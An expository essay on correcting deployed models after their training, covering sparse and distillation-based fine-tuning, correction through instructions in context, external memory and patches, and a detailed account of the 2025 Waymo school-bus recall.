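A network should keep its old abilities if training on new material changes only weights that those abilities hardly depend on. Early researchers tried to achieve this by making fewer units active for each input, but French notes that the networks then generalized less well to new examples.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, revived the idea for language models. They built a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. For each token the model looks up 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. This alone did not prevent forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore changed only the slots that a new batch of text used heavily and other text rarely used. They ranked slot i by

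$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1},$$

where c(i) is how often the batch uses the slot, |B| is the number of batches of general text (1,000 here), and |Bᵢ| is the number of those that use the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores zero, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The program then updated the 500 highest-scoring slots and left everything else alone.

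Researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a separate set of questions. Updating all the weights reduced its score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. Sparse updates, which change only a small share of the weights, reduced it by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. The ordinary model seems to have scored only about 0.14 out of 1 to begin with, so the absolute losses were smaller than these percentages suggest. Part of the improvement came from a different training rule for the sparse updates, but they still caused less forgetting under the same rule.

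This experiment is closer than most to a single correction, because the model learned one fact at a time, but each update used a batch of 64 paraphrases of that fact. The ranking picks out whatever is unusual about the new text, which can include incidental details. Paraphrasing varies those details but keeps the fact, so the slots for the fact are used most. For the car, the equivalent would be 64 simulated versions of the ambulance clip, and someone would have to decide which details could vary.

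The facts were also additions to the model's knowledge, not exceptions to a strong habit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in an outside source is the natural solution today, and they leave reasoning and coding to future work. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to pretrained models and again reports little forgetting, whereas updating all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

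### Staying close to the old answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a way to predict forgetting without any old data. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some versions by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct result. Among versions that were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

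The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its old ones. The researchers measured this by the KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where x is an input from the new task, and π₀ and π are the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer y. In a small experiment with images, this explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models 71%. The size of the weight changes, weighted by importance as in EWC, explained only 58% in the image experiment. That is some evidence that it is better to protect a network's answers than its weights.

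Reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does because it strengthens good answers that the model already sometimes gives. Suppose the car's network gives 90% to driving on, 9% to pulling over at once and 1% to pulling over just past the junction. Either way of pulling over is acceptable. The nearest acceptable distribution keeps the 9-to-1 ratio between them, so pulling over at once gets 90% and pulling over past the junction gets 10%. Imitating a driver who pulled over past the junction would push that 1% towards 100%. If we swap the two models in the formula, as the researchers do in their proof, the nearest solution is at a distance of 2.3 and the imitated one at 4.6.

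Reinforcement learning was not essential. The researchers worked out which labels for the image task required the least movement, and a network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

A confident mistake is harder to correct in this way. If the network gives the acceptable responses a combined probability of one in 1,000, even the nearest good solution for that scene is at a distance of 6.9. The experiments covered whole tasks, so they don't show how much a large change on one scene would harm performance on the others.

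In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar benefit from worked examples, without a reward. They run the same model in two roles. The "teacher" receives a question together with an expert's answer, and the "student" receives only the question. The student generates its own answer, and training moves the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's. The worked example can make the teacher much more accurate than the student. In one test of tool use, the model solved 42% of problems on its own and 100% with a worked example in its input.

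The researchers also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. In another test, a model learned three skills in sequence and kept each one, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost earlier skills as it learned new ones.

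The method used about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse in a small model that made poor use of the examples. A minor problem was that some students began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because the teacher had been given one. The researchers used sizeable sets of expert answers and left learning from user conversations to future work.

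*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026) examines failures of related methods that models use to improve their own reasoning. It distinguishes these methods from the one for adding new knowledge, so the failures may not carry over. They are still a reason to be cautious about claims that self-distillation has nearly solved continual learning.

### Learning from one passage

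In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own study notes, on both single passages and batches. They updated the model's weights on a passage, then asked it questions about the passage without the text.

| Training material | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
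| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Notes by the model after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage taught almost nothing, but a model that turned the passage into many related statements learned a useful amount. A single example can therefore be enough for a lasting change if the model can expand it. The model still got more than half the questions wrong, though, and it only had to learn information from the passages, not overcome a strong wrong habit.

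The model also needed practice at writing notes. Two rounds of training on 50 passages, with five sets of notes per passage in each round, required 500 trial updates. At 30 to 45 seconds each, these would take about four to six hours if run one after another. Scoring each trial also required questions with known answers, which a passenger's remark would not provide.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could be any program that improves the system, including one that changes the software around the model. But both that study and SEAL let the model choose only training data and settings. A model that could also change the software might handle the ambulance by writing a rule, which could be a better correction than a weight update.

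Nested Learning changes the network's design so that it can keep learning while in use. Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Their proposed model, Hope, has several memory blocks that update at different speeds. A fast block adapts to recent text, while slower blocks hold more lasting knowledge. If an update erases something from a fast block, a slower one may still hold it and can help restore it.

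The tests of Hope included learning new languages, adding new classes to a classifier and answering questions about a new body of text, among other tasks. These tasks are in some ways more demanding than learning from one correction, but they don't show whether a single remark about an ambulance would change a slow block, or whether it should.

### Why developers still freeze their models

Even if developers could update weights reliably, they would still have reasons to freeze a released model. Each change invalidates earlier reviews and approvals and requires regression testing, which checks that what worked before still works. At the earlier figure of 300,000 scenes to show a failure rate below one in 100,000, a developer who made 20 corrections a day and tested each one separately would need six million test scenes a day. Combining a week's 140 corrections into one release would require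 only 300,000 scenes for the whole week. If the release failed, engineers could look for a single faulty correction by repeatedly testing half of those that remained, which would take about eight more rounds.

Users' corrections can also be wrong, and wrong ones make up a larger share as the system improves. Suppose a car handles 999 of 1,000 ambulances properly. Passengers complain about the one mistake, but they also complain about 1% of the correct responses, perhaps because they are late and didn't hear the siren. The car receives about ten mistaken corrections for every valid one. If it had handled only 900 properly, it would have received 100 valid corrections and nine mistaken ones.

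Some users will give false corrections on purpose. A resident who dislikes traffic could repeatedly tell passing cars that they should have stopped at the end of the street. If every car immediately shared what it learned, one person could disrupt the whole fleet. Having each car learn separately would limit the damage to the cars that received false corrections, but the developer would soon have thousands of different models to test.

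Freezing and updating centrally also has the advantage that every car can have the new weights once a developer has corrected the network and tested the result. By contrast, an instructor who corrects a learner driver improves only that driver.

This matters most for rare exceptions. In the earlier fleet example, each kind of failure eventually recurred only once in ten million trips. A single car making ten trips a day would experience a given kind about once in 2,700 years. If it learned only from its own mistakes, it would almost never get to learn from this one, and it would be even less likely to use what it learned.

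### The case for learning in use

Central updates are slow, however. If a fleet meets an exception once a day and the next release is three months away, it may make the same mistake about 90 more times. A temporary hand-written rule can sometimes prevent these repeats.

Some corrections should apply to only one person or place. A passenger with a bad knee may want the car to stop on the far side of the road, but that preference doesn't belong in every car. Lin and colleagues give personalization and feedback from individual users as reasons to want models that learn from very little data. Mistakes about a preference usually do little harm and are easy to notice, so the case for freezing is much weaker than it is for emergency vehicles. Much of this information could also be stored in notes outside the weights.

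Behrouz and colleagues go further and argue for no longer dividing a model's life into a training phase and a test phase, so that it continually manages its own knowledge. This would suit an assistant that works on one long project, where what it learned last week may be more useful than anything in its original training. But testing before release depends on that division, and a developer who removed it would need another way to show that the model doesn't become less safe as it learns.

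A compromise would be to let a copy of the model learn during use and release its changes only after testing. Sparse updates could make those changes easier to manage. In the experiment with 500 memory slots, each update changed at most 512,000 numbers, about 0.04% of the model's size. Engineers could store such a change as a separate file, test it, and remove it if it caused problems. Once later corrections had changed the same slots, it would be harder to remove the change without affecting them.

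## Correcting a model by telling it in context

An engineer can also correct a model by adding one sentence to its input, without new examples, training or any change to the weights. If the engineer tells a capable language model to "pull over for any siren behind you, even at a green light" and then describes the ambulance scene, the model will very probably answer that the car should pull over. This is the main objection to the claim that rare exceptions call for retraining. The fifth premise, that in-context instruction does not last or is not reliable, is meant to answer it.

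Correcting a model in context requires that the model follow the instruction now, that the instruction outlast the session, and that the system retrieve it when a siren sounds three weeks later without applying it to ordinary green lights. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others, since a model can follow the instruction perfectly and still lose it when the passenger gets out and the session ends.

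### How a sentence changes the answer

In-context learning is a model's ability to use examples or instructions in its input for a new task while its weights stay fixed. The two-weight car can do this with a small addition. Suppose its network has another input, which is 1 when the instruction to yield to sirens is present and 0 otherwise, and a weight of −4 that counts only when the siren and the instruction occur together:

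$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{green} \;-\; 4 \times \text{siren} \times \text{instruction}.$$

The instruction lowers the ambulance scene's score from 2 to −2, so the car yields instead of driving on. An ordinary green light scores 2 with or without the instruction. The weights stay the same throughout, so the instruction works only because earlier training on scenes with instructions produced the −4.

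Language models don't have a separate input for every possible instruction. Most are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the input. For the current position, the network computes a query vector q, and for each position j it can draw on, a key k_j and a value v_j. Leaving out a scaling factor, it then passes on

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}},$$

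an average of the values in which the positions that best match the query count most.

Suppose the input contains eight labelled pictures, four each of two unfamiliar written characters, followed by a ninth picture without a label. If q·k is 3 for pictures of the same character as the ninth and 0 for the others, 95% of the attention goes to positions with the right label, and the network can copy that label. It can do this with weights that contain nothing about either character, because they only have to produce queries and keys that match when two pictures are alike.

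### Which training data produce the ability

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues used a similar task to find out where this ability comes from. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled pictures of written characters, followed by one picture to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. In some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the character to be labelled also appeared three times among the eight, so the network could copy the label from the sequence instead. Natural data are often bursty too; for example, a news story that mentions a rare name once usually mentions it again.

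The test used characters absent from training and gave them random labels, so that only copying could work. Networks did better when more of their training sequences were bursty, and when the training data contained 1,600 characters instead of 100, which made each one rarer. Giving a character several possible labels or more varied handwriting also helped. These changes probably favour copying because they make it harder to rely on stored labels.

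Most of the networks were good at either copying labels or storing them, but not both. Networks were good at both when their training data followed a Zipf distribution in which the i-th most common item had a frequency proportional to 1/i, as in the earlier traffic example and roughly as with words in natural languages. These networks stored the labels of the ten most common characters and could still copy labels for new ones, but they never stored the labels of the rarer characters, where their accuracy stayed at chance.

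A long tail can therefore leave a network's weights poor at handling rare cases, but also lead the network to develop a way of handling them from context. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers who even out their datasets may be missing an opportunity, so the oversampling that helped with neglected groups may have a drawback. The result also depends on the type of network. Recurrent networks, an older design, never did better than chance on new characters, even with matching size and training data. The experiment used small networks and simple pictures, so it suggests a plausible origin for large language models' ability to learn from context but doesn't prove it.

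### The same text in the input and in the weights

A model that can learn from context may infer more from a text in its input than from the same text in its training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either put a set of invented facts into Gemini 1.5 Flash's input or fine-tuned the model on them, usually for 200 to 1,000 updates, and then asked it questions that required some inference.

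The largest difference came from 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For example, one description might be that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the test question would be who directed it, with four names to choose from. The model was right almost every time when the whole set was in its input. After fine-tuning on the set, it was almost never right, although guessing would have given 25%. It always chose names that had appeared as answers in its training examples.

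The advantage of context was smaller or absent in other tests. It was still noticeable with 100 comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and much stronger with 69 syllogisms. In a larger set of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, context gave better results on reversed statements and syllogisms. It barely helped when the only fact given about a category was the broader category it belonged to, and the model had to work out the rest. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with context than after fine-tuning.

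Models also seem to use context better when the material is familiar. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy from context fell considerably. This is encouraging for the ambulance example, since a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about sirens and right of way.

In a preliminary test, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming formulas. Putting examples in context worked better than fine-tuning when there were only a few, but adding more to the context made little difference, while fine-tuning kept improving. This would favour telling a model about an exception in context when it first comes up and training on it once there are enough examples.

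### Following a stated rule now

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten leading models could use new information from documents, which is harder than following a single sentence. Experts wrote 500 documents and 1,899 tasks that depended on them. The documents contained information the models were very unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered scientific definitions and the manuals of new products. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%.

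One task gave the model a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and demanded that the model call a nonexistent override function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused this conspicuous demand, but the delivery plan it offered instead left out a request for airspace clearance, which the manual required elsewhere.

The scores are low partly because an answer must meet every requirement on a list, and the lists average 16.6 items. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. If the model had an independent 76% chance of meeting each requirement, it would pass a 17-item list only about 1% of the time, so its misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

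GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by missing just one requirement. In three quarters of these, it missed a local rule, such as one about format, order or a special case. For example, a document might require a particular warning whenever an event number is missing from a log. A model that noticed the gap but didn't write the warning would fail. About 77% of such rules could not be inferred from the user's question, but nearly all were in the document.

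When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of the rules on which the benchmark graded it. Having the model write the list, answer, check the answer against the list and repair it raised the share of solved tasks to 28.14%. Twelve other methods, including several that search the document for relevant passages, improved the result by less than one point or made it worse. A search based on the user's question can easily miss a rule that the question doesn't hint at. Similarly, a system that searched its stored corrections for what to do at a green light could miss one about sirens.

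A model can also overlook a rule because there is too much text. All the models that Dou and colleagues compared by input length did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate of solved tasks dropped by over 20% between the shortest inputs and the longest. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about a car with a thousand corrections in its context than about a car with one.

A model may notice a rule and still follow a strong habit instead. Dou and colleagues included altered versions of real facts in their tasks, which conflict with what models learned in training, and found that GPT-5.2 often violated constraints stated explicitly in a document. It solved only 18.1% of the tasks, fewer than its predecessor. But the scores don't distinguish between cases where a model missed a rule and cases where it noticed the rule but followed habit. CounterCount isolates the effect of habit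 better, and the models tested there still got nearly half of the altered pictures wrong after a one-sentence warning.

An instruction that usually works could still fail on exceptions if the model is very unlikely to handle them correctly without it. Suppose an instruction multiplies the odds of pulling over by 100. It would raise a 10% chance of pulling over to 92%, but a 0.1% chance to only 9%. Real models may not follow this formula, but developers who test an instruction on cases where the model already pulls over fairly often could badly overestimate how well it works in cases where the model almost never does.

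The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models Dou and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies have since released stronger models, so those scores probably understate what current systems can do. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested ten models on 405 tasks built from everyday material such as long group chats and personal records. The best model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Passengers' remarks are more like a group chat than a manual, so a system that learned from them would also have to handle such material.

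### Later in the same conversation

An instruction can lose its effect well before the session ends. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations in which users either gave a complete task at once or revealed it over several turns. When the task came in pieces, the performance of the 15 models dropped by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models became slightly less capable and much less reliable, and they did not recover once they had gone wrong.

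This is only indirect evidence about the ambulance sentence, because the passenger gives that correction all at once. It is more relevant to a correction that arrives in parts, such as "you should have pulled over", then "because of the siren", and a minute later "no, not for that one, it's across the barrier". A model that had already interpreted the correction as "pull over at this junction" might keep that interpretation.

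*SeDT* (2026) describes the remedies that Laban and Hayashi tried. Software can restate all the earlier instructions at the last turn or at every turn. It can also start a new conversation, which improved performance but discards the history. Restating a single rule adds little text and is probably sufficient. The software would put the siren sentence into the input every time the car made a decision, so the sentence would never be far back in a long record. With thousands of rules, though, the restated text would become a long document.

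### Carrying the correction into the next trip

A system can store the passenger's correction, "you should have pulled over", and add it to the model's input on later trips. This takes four steps, and each can fail.

The system has to write a note based on the remark and the scene. A good note would be "if a vehicle with its siren on comes up behind on the same side of the road, pull over, even at a green light". A bad one would be "pull over at this junction", which fits the remark equally well. This is the scope problem from the third premise, and the system has to solve it with whatever it already knows about ambulances.

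*Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022) describes MemPrompt, a system that makes such errors easier to catch. With each answer, the model also writes a sentence explaining how it understood the task, and the user can correct that explanation. In one example, the model is given a sentence about a man who "has started using again" after his mother's death, and it takes the sentence to be about spending money. If the car displayed "ordinary green light, road clear", the passenger would see that it had missed the siren and could reply "there was a siren behind us", which is a more useful correction than "you should have pulled over".

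The system has to index the note so that it can find it later. MemPrompt keeps a growing table of user feedback, with each past query as the key. If the key for the car's note described the whole scene, most of it would be about the junction, the traffic and the green light, and the system would retrieve the note at the wrong times. If the key were "ambulance", the system might not retrieve the note for a fire engine.

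At the next siren, the system tries to retrieve the correction by comparing the new scene with the keys of its stored notes. It won't find the note if the microphones or the siren detector missed the siren. It can also retrieve the note when there is no siren. Suppose one scene in 10,000 has a siren, and the lookup retrieves the note in 95% of those scenes and 0.1% of all others. There will then be about ten false matches for every correct one.

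In the **application** step, the model has the note and the scene and must still act correctly. It may drive on as it usually does, or pull over for an ambulance on the far side of a divided road because the note didn't mention barriers. If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the car will respond correctly to about 81% of sirens. That would be much better than always driving on, but the car would still respond wrongly to almost one siren in five.

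Engineers can read the note, which is its advantage over a weight update. They can see whether the failure came from the wording, the key, the lookup or the final decision, and they can delete a bad note without affecting anything else.

### Keeping edits outside the weights

How much harm a false match does depends on what the system does with the note. MemPrompt adds it to the model's input, so the model can disregard a rule about sirens when there is no siren. SERAC, the method in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), gives the lookup more power. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds a store of edits, a classifier that estimates whether an edit applies to the new input, and a second model that answers when one does. In outline,

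$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if no stored edit has a scope score of at least } 0.5,\\ h(z^*, x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where z* is the edit with the highest score and h is the second model. In one demonstration, a chatbot that had said it loved bananas said, after an edit, that it didn't like them. When the classifier finds no match, the system gives exactly the answer it gave before, which protects ordinary green lights better than any weight update. But a false match replaces the original answer altogether.

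The classifier has to learn what falls within an edit's scope. The survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) describes SERAC's drawback as its heavy dependence on datasets of edits to train the classifier and the second model. Still, developers train them once and can then add many corrections, so they don't need a new dataset for each exception.

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) also separates deciding whether a correction applies from carrying it out. A patch is a sentence of the form "if c, then q". One part of the system estimates the probability g that condition c holds for the input, and another works out the answer in the light of q. A natural way to combine them is

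$$p(y \mid x) = g\, p_{\text{patch}}(y \mid x) + (1-g)\, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose that in the ambulance scene, the car's network gives pulling over a probability of 5% if it doesn't apply the patch and 98% if it does. If g is 0.9, the combined probability is about 89%. At an ordinary green light, where g is 0.01, the patch raises the probability of pulling over by only about one percentage point.

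In a patch, a person states a rule and when it applies, and the model uses it on cases the person never labelled. On two tasks, one to seven patches worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on up to 100 examples, and they were less prone to shortcuts. This is some of the most direct evidence that a correction doesn't need a set of new examples. However, the model must first be fine-tuned to use patches, and the paper leaves applying several at once to future work. A system with many rare exceptions would need to combine patches, since an officer waving cars on and an ambulance coming up behind can occur in the same scene.

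### Notebooks that agents keep

More recent systems let the model write its own notes as it works. The banking assistant described at the start did this, but it repeated the same tasks, so that experiment didn't show how well such notes carry over to new tasks.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of related tasks. In one, the model plays poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In another, it answers questions about a database whose structure changes during the sequence. The paper measures gain by comparing a system that carries information from task to task with the same system reset before each one.

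The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page covers 301 tasks in six sequences. On its scoring scale, 0 is a baseline without memory and 1 is a reference ceiling. The reward score uses the same baseline for every system, while the gain score uses each system's own.

| Model | How it carries information forward | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Earlier tasks stay in the input | 0.196 | 0.241 |
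| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.4 | Earlier tasks stay in the input | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a memory system | 0.148 | 0.224 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, another memory system | 0.066 | 0.077 |

All of these systems improved with experience, so information from earlier tasks helped with later ones, but they were still far from the ceiling. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in the input beats the dedicated memory systems. The rewards in the table support this, but Mem0 had a larger gain than the plain history with the same model, so the result depends somewhat on the measure. The full history also has to fit in the input, and a car's record of several years wouldn't.

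The researchers found that agents often overfitted to recent observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. For the ambulance, the corresponding errors would be a note that applies only to that junction and a good note that the system never retrieves. When the database changes, a correct note can also go out of date. If a city converts a junction to a roundabout, somebody has to remove or rewrite the notes about its traffic lights.

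The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on the leaderboard are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and both companies have released newer models since. Opus 4.7 did not beat the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard, so a stronger model may not automatically be better at using its own experience.

### Training the instruction into the weights

A developer may not want to depend on retrieval, or to fill every input with rules. Context distillation trains the model to behave without the instruction as it did with it. For scenes x, a developer minimizes

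$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{instruction}, x)\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where π₀ is the original model, which has the instruction in its input, and π_θ is the model in training, which doesn't. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues works on the same principle, with worked examples in place of an instruction.

Lampinen and colleagues tested a related approach. They put the training text into a model's input, asked the model to write rephrasings and inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. On the fictional celebrities, fine-tuning on the original text alone had almost always failed, but fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as having the text in context. On the larger set of articles, it often did better. A model can thus do some of its reasoning in advance and store the results in its weights, instead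 of repeating that reasoning each time.

This is still retraining, with the usual regression tests and risk of forgetting, but people don't have to label new examples because the original model, given the siren sentence, supplies the response to each scene. A developer still has to choose the scenes. If sirens occur in one scene in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 contains one siren scene on average, and the instruction should change nothing in the others. The developer would have to find or simulate more siren scenes, and include close cases such as parked ambulances to keep the model from applying the rule too broadly. The new model would also copy the original's mistakes. If the original ignored the instruction in 10% of siren scenes, training would teach the new model to do the same.

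### Systems that do not take instructions in words

The invented car's network has inputs for images and sound but none for sentences, so the passenger's remark cannot affect what it does. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, networks learned new labels from pictures, which shows that in-context learning doesn't strictly require language. A driving network could in principle take a few earlier scenes and their correct responses as part of its input, then copy the response from the scene most similar to the current one.

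A driving model would learn to use examples given in context only if its training data made doing so useful. In ordinary driving data, the same weather, road and traffic persist for minutes, but an ambulance rarely appears three times within one short recording. Developers could build such sequences from their archives. Even then, one clip of an ambulance with the response "pull over" would still not show which situations the correction covers, whereas a sentence can name the siren.

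Driving models that accept instructions, such as the one in *Drive My Way*, remove the most basic obstacle to correction in context, because the passenger's words reach the part of the system that drives. The model may also have already learned from text what a siren means. A developer could send one sentence to every car in a fleet on the same day, instead of waiting months for a release, and a remote operator could send one for a single difficult scene. These possibilities make it much harder to argue that a driving system can't be corrected by being told.

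However, the model must still detect the siren, and the words must change how it steers. It is also unclear how reliable the correction would be, because tests on text can't measure how often a car would follow the siren sentence despite a strong tendency to go at green. A sentence sent to the whole fleet changes how every car drives, even though the weights stay the same. The developer would have to test it on ordinary green lights as carefully as new weights, so much of the delay would remain.

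## Driverless cars, emergency vehicles and stopped school buses

Driverless taxis have had trouble with both emergency vehicles and stopped school buses. The school-bus failures are the better test of the argument for retraining, because public records cover the first known incident, a software fix and the year that followed. These failures involved Waymo's taxis. Waymo is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

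Three faults could make a car mishandle an exception. In the ambulance scene, the car might not detect the ambulance. It might detect the ambulance but predict its movements wrongly, for example by expecting it to turn off before the junction. Or it might do both correctly and still choose to drive on. An onlooker could not tell these faults apart, but they need different corrections.

### Flashing lights and blocked ambulances

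Emergency lights can make a vehicle harder to detect. *PaniCar* (2025) measured this effect in object detectors for driver-assistance systems. These detectors give each object they find a confidence score, and the software ignores objects that score below a threshold. The researchers made four recordings of a detector's confidence that a car was present, with the car's emergency lights off for the first 30 seconds and on for the last 30. Frequency analysis showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second in all four recordings when the lights were on, and no such peak when they were off. The detector's confidence was rising and falling with the flashes, and in some frames the detector missed the car.

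At that frequency, one cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, and a car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers 12 metres in that time. Engineers could lower the threshold so that confidence no longer dips below it, but the detector would then report more objects that aren't there. They could also make the software keep tracking a vehicle for a second or so after the detector loses it.

The result matters for testing because emergency lights can interfere with detection as well as change how a car should respond. A detector's score on ordinary cars may therefore overstate how well it will detect an approaching ambulance. The experiment doesn't show that Waymo's cars miss ambulances, because those cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and neither depends on how a lamp looks to a camera.

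In July 2026, NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions to the "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said driverless cars had got in the way of fire crews and ambulances and had entered scenes where responders were still at work. He also said that the cars had missed signs of an emergency such as flares, cones, smoke and flashing lights.

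Failing to recognise a flare is a detection fault, but a blocked ambulance could result from any of the three. Morrison's list also includes opposite mistakes. A car that drives into an emergency scene is too ready to proceed, while one that blocks an ambulance may be too ready to stop. A general rule to stop for emergency lights, added to correct the first mistake, could easily make the second more common.

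### From the Atlanta video to the recall

US school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a hinged stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a bus displaying them, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). This rule is an exception to two common habits, which are to pass a parked bus with care and to stop, look and go at an ordinary stop sign.

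On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and drove away along the whole left side, past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

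Waymo gave its explanation that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could drive on because the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

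The cars had recognised the bus, but they made a wrong prediction and applied a sensible rule in the wrong situation. The rule was to get out of the way, which is what the invented car should have done for the ambulance. Here, it overrode the duty to stay still, so the failure was partly a conflict between two rules. After the fix, getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying put for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It is unclear from the filing whether engineers wrote a rule, retrained a network or did both.

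The correction took eight weeks. The first failure that Waymo later linked to the fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. This may be the Atlanta incident, although the two descriptions differ. Engineers analysing a rise in such events found the cause in October. On 30 October, a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 citations for illegal passes caused by the fault, the last on 14 November.

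The recall itself did not change how the cars drove, because all 3,067 already had the new software when Waymo filed the papers on 10 December. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

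### Incidents after the update

By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one case, according to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove on "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road.

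Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the last cars did not receive it until 17 November. CBS News reported that another violation occurred on 1 December, bringing Austin's count to 20. That violation is much stronger evidence, because all the cars had the fix by then.

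In early December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. A session like this provides varied examples of buses but few of the traffic around them, and it can't change how the fleet drives until engineers use what they learned in a new software release. So the later violations don't show that the examples were useless.

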